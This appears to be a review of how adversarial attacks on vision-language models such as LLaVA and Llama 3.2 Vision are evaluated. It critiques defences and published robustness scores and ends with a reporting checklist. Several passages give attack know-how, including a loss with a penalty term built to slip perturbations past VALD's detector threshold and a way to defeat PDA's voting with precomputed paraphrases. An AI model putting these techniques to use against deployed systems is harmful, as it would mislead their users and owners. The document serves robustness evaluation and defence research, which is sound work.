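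The main test is ordinary PGD at 2/255. Under this attack, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was 44.5% without the defence and 75.4% with it. The optimisation didn't include the paraphrases or the simpler questions, so this result alone could reflect the same mismatch as in the prompt experiments. *PDA* therefore adds three EOT attacks, which average the loss over random paraphrases, random ways of splitting the question, or both. The table gives VQAv2 accuracy in per cent.

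| Attack | No defence | PDA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45 | 75 |
| EOT over paraphrases | 41 | 72 |
| EOT over ways of splitting | 40 | 70 |
| EOT over both | 42 | 74 |

*PDA* concludes that the defence's gains are not merely due to a mismatch between attack and defence. Running these attacks is clearly better than testing only with PGD, and the defence kept a lead of about 30 points. But some of the results suggest that the attacks were weak.

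The attack over both sources of randomness should match the defence best, yet it did less damage than either of the other two EOT attacks and lowered the defended accuracy by only one point compared with PGD. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The undefended column, which is more informative, shows that all three EOT attacks did more damage than PGD on the original question, even though PGD optimised for that question and the EOT attacks optimised for other versions of it. PGD must therefore have missed better perturbations for the original question.

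PGD also left the undefended model with 39% accuracy at 8/255, even though Schlarmann and colleagues had reduced the same model's accuracy to zero at half that radius. The clean scores differ (86.2% in *PDA* and 74.5% in the earlier work), so the protocols were not identical, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

The description of the EOT attacks also leaves out how many draws and steps they used, and how they followed the gradient through GPT-4.1-mini, whose weights are not public. An attacker could avoid needing that gradient, because PDA generates its paraphrases and simpler questions without using the image. The attacker can therefore generate a few hundred of them in advance, then try to make the vision-language model answer the simpler questions wrongly, which requires only that model's gradients. If most of those answers are wrong, the vote will usually be wrong too.

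Comparisons with other defences also depend on the attack. Under PGD at 2/255, PDA's 75.4% is ahead of the 70.3% that LLaVA reached with FARE. Under EOT over ways of splitting, PDA fell to 70% and lost that lead. FARE's score might also fall under a stronger attack. A fair comparison would use the strongest attack available against each defence.

*PDA* reports that JPEG compression alone raised accuracy under PGD from 45% to 68%, more than three quarters of PDA's gain. Evaluators can use a trivial change like this, or a string of random characters in front of the prompt, as a control. If the control does nearly as well as the proposed defence, the test is probably measuring how fragile the perturbations are.

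The transfer attacks add little evidence about PDA, because they hardly harmed the undefended model. Its accuracy on VQAv2 stayed between 75% and 79%, compared with 79% to 81% with PDA. In another test, GPT-5 had 81% accuracy on attack images made using LLaVA, and PDA raised this to 90%. Without GPT-5's accuracy on unattacked images, both with and without PDA, we can't tell how much of that gain comes from resisting the attack rather than from answering ordinary questions better.

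### VALD and the problem of detectors

VALD first tries to recognise altered images and then repairs only the captions that look suspicious. It makes ten changed versions of the image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression, and compares their encoder vectors with the vector of the original:

S(x) = (1/K) · Σ_k sim( z(x), z(T_k(x)) )

Here z is the encoder's output, T₁ … T_K are the changes, and sim is a similarity measure. If S(x) is at or above a threshold τ, VALD treats the image as clean and returns the model's ordinary caption. Otherwise the model captions the image and all ten changed versions. If the captions differ greatly, a larger language model combines what they have in common into a new caption.

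*VALD* tests its defence against three attacks (MF-ii, MixAttack and M-Attack), all of which are older than the defence, so none was designed to evade its detector. *VALD* argues that the defence can handle even attacks optimised for the target model, because it doesn't depend on how the image was altered. But an attack optimised for the model is not necessarily optimised for the model with its detector. The EOT attacks on PDA were at least an attempt to target the model and its defence together.

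The threshold gives no protection against such an attacker. *VALD* sets it using clean images alone, so that about 5% of them fail the check. This controls the number of false alarms but says nothing about how many altered images will pass. An image that passes gets the undefended model's caption, so the attacker only has to beat the first check. The evaluator can add that check to the attack:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · max(0, τ − S(x + δ))

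The second term is a penalty that is zero once the image passes, and λ sets its weight. If τ is 0.90 and the altered image has a similarity of 0.84, the penalty is 0.06λ. Because JPEG compression involves rounding, the attack would treat that step as the identity when computing gradients. An EOT attack over the same crops, blurs and compressions might pass without the penalty, because a perturbation that survives those changes tends to keep the image's vectors similar across them. M-Attack's search already uses random crops, so it is the most relevant of the three attacks here, but it doesn't optimise for VALD's other changes or its threshold.

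The penalty requires gradients for 11 versions of the image at each step, but only through the encoder. The language model processes only one image, so this test should take much less compute than an EOT attack with ten draws through the whole model.

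## Judging a published single-attack result

Most readers of a robustness paper can't rerun its attack, but they can use published numbers to check whether the clean score is normal for the model, what counts as a correct answer under the metric, how the score changes with the radius, and what other attacks have done to similar models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, which compares two undefended models, gives enough detail for all four checks.

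### The attack and its results

The models are LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta. Llama uses cross-attention, as OpenFlamingo does, instead of LLaVA's projection layer. The researchers drew 500 random questions from the VQAv2 validation set and ran untargeted PGD in half precision, reportedly for 5 to 30 steps. The attack follows the gradient of the whole model's loss and changes only the image. The table gives accuracy under attack and the drop from the clean score, which was 87.4% for LLaVA and 42.8% for Llama.

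| Radius | LLaVA | Drop | Llama | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 7.0 | 36.2 | 6.6 |
| 4/255 | 80.6 | 6.8 | 32.4 | 10.4 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 8.4 | 33.0 | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 10.6 | 36.2 | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 31.4 | 10.2 |

Llama's last run broke off and had to start again on a different sample, with a clean score of 41.6%.

The researchers conclude that both models are vulnerable and that Llama is the more robust of the two in this setup. They suggest that Llama's cross-attention and larger training set may explain the difference, and that high benchmark accuracy doesn't imply robustness.

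### Are the models vulnerable?

The first conclusion follows from the attack. At 2/255, LLaVA got 35 fewer questions right than on clean images and Llama got 33 fewer, so harmful perturbations of that size exist for both models. The two largest radii add little evidence, because they let an attacker erase or replace the photograph. The paper's reported maximum, a 36.0-point drop for LLaVA, comes from the 255/255 run.

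The results don't show how vulnerable the models are. LLaVA-13B still had 80.4% accuracy at 2/255, but stronger attacks have brought the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B close to zero. At 2/255, the attack ensemble in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (DAFT) reduced the 7B model's accuracy to 7.7% on VQAv2, and the one in *Robust-LLaVA* reduced it to 4.28%. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reduced it to 0.3% at 4/255. The 13B model's larger language model hardly protects it, since Mei and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 37.6% at 4/255 by attacking only the encoder.

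Part of this difference comes from the metric. The paper calls it the standard VQA accuracy, but the scoring code it describes is more lenient. An answer counts as fully correct if it matches any one of the human answers, or if either text contains the other. An answer that only one person in ten gave therefore scores 1 instead of the standard 0.3. The containment rule would also accept "I don't know" or "snow" whenever one of the ten people answered "no", because both contain those letters.

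The lenient rule probably helps explain why LLaVA's clean score is 87.4%, when Mei and colleagues measured 75.6% for the same model. It also counts some successful attacks as failures. If the attack changes "yes" to "no", or turns a short answer into a rambling sentence, the new answer has a fair chance of matching one person's answer. But the metric can't account for the whole gap between 80% and nearly zero, because the FARE pipeline pushes the model towards the answer "Maybe", which the lenient rule would nearly always mark wrong too.

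The choice of attack label may also matter. The paper describes the loss as the model's internal loss for its output, but its update formula contains only the image and the question, not an answer. The code may use the model's own clean answer or one of the human answers as the label. If it mistakenly used the words of the prompt, the attack would mainly make the question less probable and would affect the answer only indirectly. A reader would have to check the code to see which label was used.

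### Is Llama more robust?

The claim that Llama is more robust is based on its smaller maximum drop, 10.4 points compared with 36.0 for LLaVA. The two maximums occur at different radii, and at 4/255, where Llama's occurs, LLaVA lost only 6.8 points. Llama also lost more than LLaVA at 8/255, and the drops were nearly equal at 2/255. Llama has a clear advantage only at 128/255 and above, where the image may no longer be recognisable. With 500 questions, the differences of up to four points at the smaller radii could be due to chance.

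Llama's results also suggest that the attack on it failed. The model's accuracy was 32.4% at 4/255 and 37.4% at 128/255, although worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. If both runs used the same questions, the model got at least 25 questions wrong at the smaller radius and right at the larger one. A search that doesn't use the larger radius would also produce Llama's flat results, which the researchers interpret as stability under stronger attacks.

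The researchers, however, attribute the clean score of 41.6% in the repeated run to every run drawing its own random sample. If so, the rise of five points could be chance. But Llama's clean score was exactly 42.8% in all five of the other runs, which would be very unlikely with five different samples, so the questions were most likely the same.

To show that Llama is more robust, the researchers would need evidence that the attack was equally strong on both models, such as results from much longer runs. Using the same settings doesn't guarantee this. They acknowledge that they ran only untargeted PGD and could not fully explore the number of steps and the step size.

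Llama's low clean accuracy makes comparing the drops misleading, even if the attacks were equally strong. Meta reports 75.2% for this model on VQAv2. The researchers think their prompt format, image preprocessing or generation settings explain most of the difference between their score and Meta's, and argue that measuring the drop from each model's own clean score reduces the problem. But the drop depends on how many questions the model answered correctly before the attack. A model that couldn't see the images and answered "yes" to every question would have a drop of zero.

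Suppose, for illustration, that each model would get 30% of the questions right without the image. If an attack hid the image completely, LLaVA would lose 57.4 points and Llama 12.8. Llama's largest drop would be 81% of its possible loss and LLaVA's 63%, so the ranking would reverse. Dividing each drop by the clean score instead also favours LLaVA at the four smaller radii, where LLaVA lost 8% to 12% of its accuracy and Llama lost 15% to 24%. Neither calculation gives a reliable ranking, because the attacks were weak and nobody has measured how many questions each model can answer without the image. The remedy is to correct the setup until Llama's clean score is near 75% and rerun the attacks.

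There is also little reason to credit cross-attention for the difference. The two models also have different encoders, language models and training data, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. OpenFlamingo has cross-attention too, and Schlarmann and Hein reduced its accuracy on OK-VQA to about 1% at 4/255. The paper cites a test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier that Meta designed for use with Llama 3.2 Vision. In that test, PGD at 8/255 raised the classifier's error rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%.

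These results don't support the last conclusion, that robustness doesn't follow from benchmark accuracy, though it may well be true. The results come from two models whose ranking is unknown, and LLaVA had the higher accuracy at every radius.

### How other recent papers test robustness

The amount of searching behind published scores varies widely. Several recent papers on robust encoders use the FARE pipeline or a version of it. At the low end, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, ran one gradient attack on the encoders of four open models. The table covers the main untargeted tests in six papers from 2025 and 2026. The papers aren't a random sample, so the table can't show how common each practice is.

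| Work | Attack | Steps per run | Labels | Precision | Radius | Images | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust-LLaVA* | APGD ensemble | 100 | Several | Half, then single | 2/255 to 8/255 | 500 per dataset | Built in |
| Wang and colleagues | FARE pipeline | 100 | Several | Half, then single | 4/255, 8/255 | 500 per dataset | Built in |
| DAFT | APGD in two stages | 100 | Not specified | Half, then single | 2/255 to 8/255 | 1,000 per dataset | Built in |
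| Malik and colleagues | Single APGD and an ensemble | 100 | One; several | Half; half, then single | 2/255 to 8/255 | 500 per dataset | Built in; EOT for added noise |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* | PGD | Reportedly 5 to 30 | Unclear | Half | 2/255 to 255/255 | 500 | No defence |
| Zini and colleagues | Iterative attack on the encoder | 50 | None | Not specified | About 13/255 to 51/255 | 1,000 | No defence |

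"Built in" means that the defence is in the model's weights, so it needs no separate adaptive test.

Zini and colleagues' results show how much a conclusion can depend on the attacker's goal. Their targeted attack tried to make each model describe a different, randomly chosen picture. On Phi-3.5-Vision, it succeeded for 2.0% of the images at a radius of 0.05 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) and for 1.6% at both 0.10 and 0.20. They call the model highly robust based on these results. But at a radius of 0.05, their untargeted attack made the same model's description wrong for 93.0% of the images. They accept that none of the four models meaningfully resists untargeted attacks.

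The targeted results are weak evidence. The success rate didn't rise when the radius grew fourfold, which suggests that the search was stuck. The attack also used only the encoder, and a full-model attack might have done better. The true success rate may even be zero, because a language model judged whether each description matched the target picture. If it wrongly matches one pair of unrelated descriptions in 50, an attack that has no effect would appear to succeed 2% of the time. Comparing descriptions of unrelated clean pictures would have measured that error rate. The untargeted attack needs a similar control to measure how often the judge finds a difference between descriptions of a photograph and of a copy with a little random noise.

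Readers also have to convert the radius to units of 1/255. A radius of 0.05 is 12.75/255, more than three times the 4/255 that most tests of robust encoders include.

Using the FARE pipeline doesn't make scores comparable across papers either. For LLaVA with FARE⁴ at 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues got a CIDEr score of 40.9 on COCO, while Wang and colleagues got 52.8. On VQAv2, both teams got 30.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because they drew a different random sample. The sample can't be the only difference, because the clean scores also differ (102.4 and 106.8), and both teams measured those on all the available images. A new encoder that scored 48 in a third paper would beat FARE⁴ by one of these measurements and lose to it by the other. Determining which encoder is better requires running both on the same images in the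 same setup.

A strong attack also doesn't make a small difference between models reliable. At 2/255, DAFT scored 30.1% on average over four question datasets and FARE scored 29.0%. With 1,000 questions per dataset, the gap of 1.1 points is about one standard error if the two scores vary independently. Per-question scores for both models would show whether DAFT's advantage is more consistent than this estimate suggests.

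### The case for a single attack

The best argument for a single attack is that more people can run it. Zini and colleagues needed about 100 seconds to attack one image through the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. On the two models they measured, using only the encoder also lowered memory use from about 45% of an 80-gigabyte GPU to about 15%, which would fit on a much smaller card. The full-model attack probably failed more because of its settings than because of a general weakness in such attacks, but using only the encoder does save compute.

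A single attack is also easier to reproduce than a pipeline because it has fewer settings. If two teams run the same attack on the same images and get different scores, they have fewer possible causes to check. A fixed attack can also become a common reference point, as the 2023 protocol did, as long as everyone uses the same images and prompt too.

One attack is often enough to show that a model isn't robust. In a side experiment, *Robust-LLaVA* gives LLaVA two encoders, plain CLIP and the robust AdvXL-G, hoping to combine CLIP's better clean performance with AdvXL-G's robustness. The clean COCO score rose from 110.40 with AdvXL-G alone to 125.94 with both. But 100 steps of APGD in half precision at 4/255 lowered the combined model's score to 18.07, which is enough to reject the combination as a defence.

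In one case from the same experiment, a single attack isn't enough. When FARE⁴ replaced CLIP as the second encoder, the score under attack was 64.76, compared with 93.21 for AdvXL-G alone. The paper infers that a model with two encoders is about as robust as the weaker one. That is plausible, but the size of the loss is uncertain because the ensemble lowered the score for AdvXL-G alone well below 93.21.

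A single attack is therefore a good first test for a long list of candidate defences. Researchers can drop any candidate it breaks and run the attacks that need more compute only on the few that remain. Limited compute is a weaker reason to stop at a single attack when a paper's main claim is that a model is robust. The FARE pipeline was faster than the 2023 single attack in Schlarmann and colleagues' comparison. The DAFT team used their two-stage attack even for side experiments, on at least 15 versions of their encoder and six datasets.

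### What a report should state

A reader can judge a robustness score if the report gives the following information.

1. The exact model version, prompt, image preprocessing and text-generation settings, with the clean score on the attacked images and a published clean score for the same model. A large difference between the clean scores, like Llama's, needs an explanation before the attack results mean much.
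2. The scoring code, or every departure from the standard metric. For questions, the report should also give the model's accuracy with an unrelated photograph in place of each original.
3. How many images the evaluator attacked, how they chose them, and whether every model and radius used the same ones. A list of image identifiers answers all of this.
4. What the attacker knows and can change, and which parts of the model the gradient passes through. If there is a defence outside the weights, the report should explain how the attack takes it into account.
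5. The loss and the attack labels, including how the evaluator picked a label when people gave several answers. For targeted attacks, this means the full target texts and the rule for counting a success.
6. The optimiser, number of steps, initial step size, starting point, number of restarts and numerical precision.
7. The radius on the 0–255 scale, and whether the evaluator rounded the altered image to whole pixel values before computing the score.
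8. How the evaluator combined several runs, including any threshold at which an image dropped out.
9. The strength checks and their results. The most useful are a much longer attack on a subset, the same attack on an undefended version of the model, and a count of the images whose scores rose with the radius.
10. The uncertainty of each score and of the differences between models. Zini and colleagues repeated their attacks four times and gave the standard deviation, which shows how far the results vary between runs but not whether the attack is strong.

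A report of targeted attacks should give a caption score next to the success rate. Wang and colleagues point out that the success rate alone favours models that ignore the image, because an irrelevant caption counts as a successful defence. At 4/255, their targeted attacks never succeeded against LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ or with their own most robust model. But the average CIDEr score under those attacks was 65.2 with TeCoA⁴ and 107.8 with their model, which means the captions were far better with their model.

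The most useful supplement is the altered images, with the model's output for each. Other researchers can then rescore the outputs with a different metric, check that no pixel changed by more than the radius, and start a stronger attack from the images. With the images from *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, a reader could test those from Llama's 4/255 run against its 128/255 results in minutes, without computing gradients.
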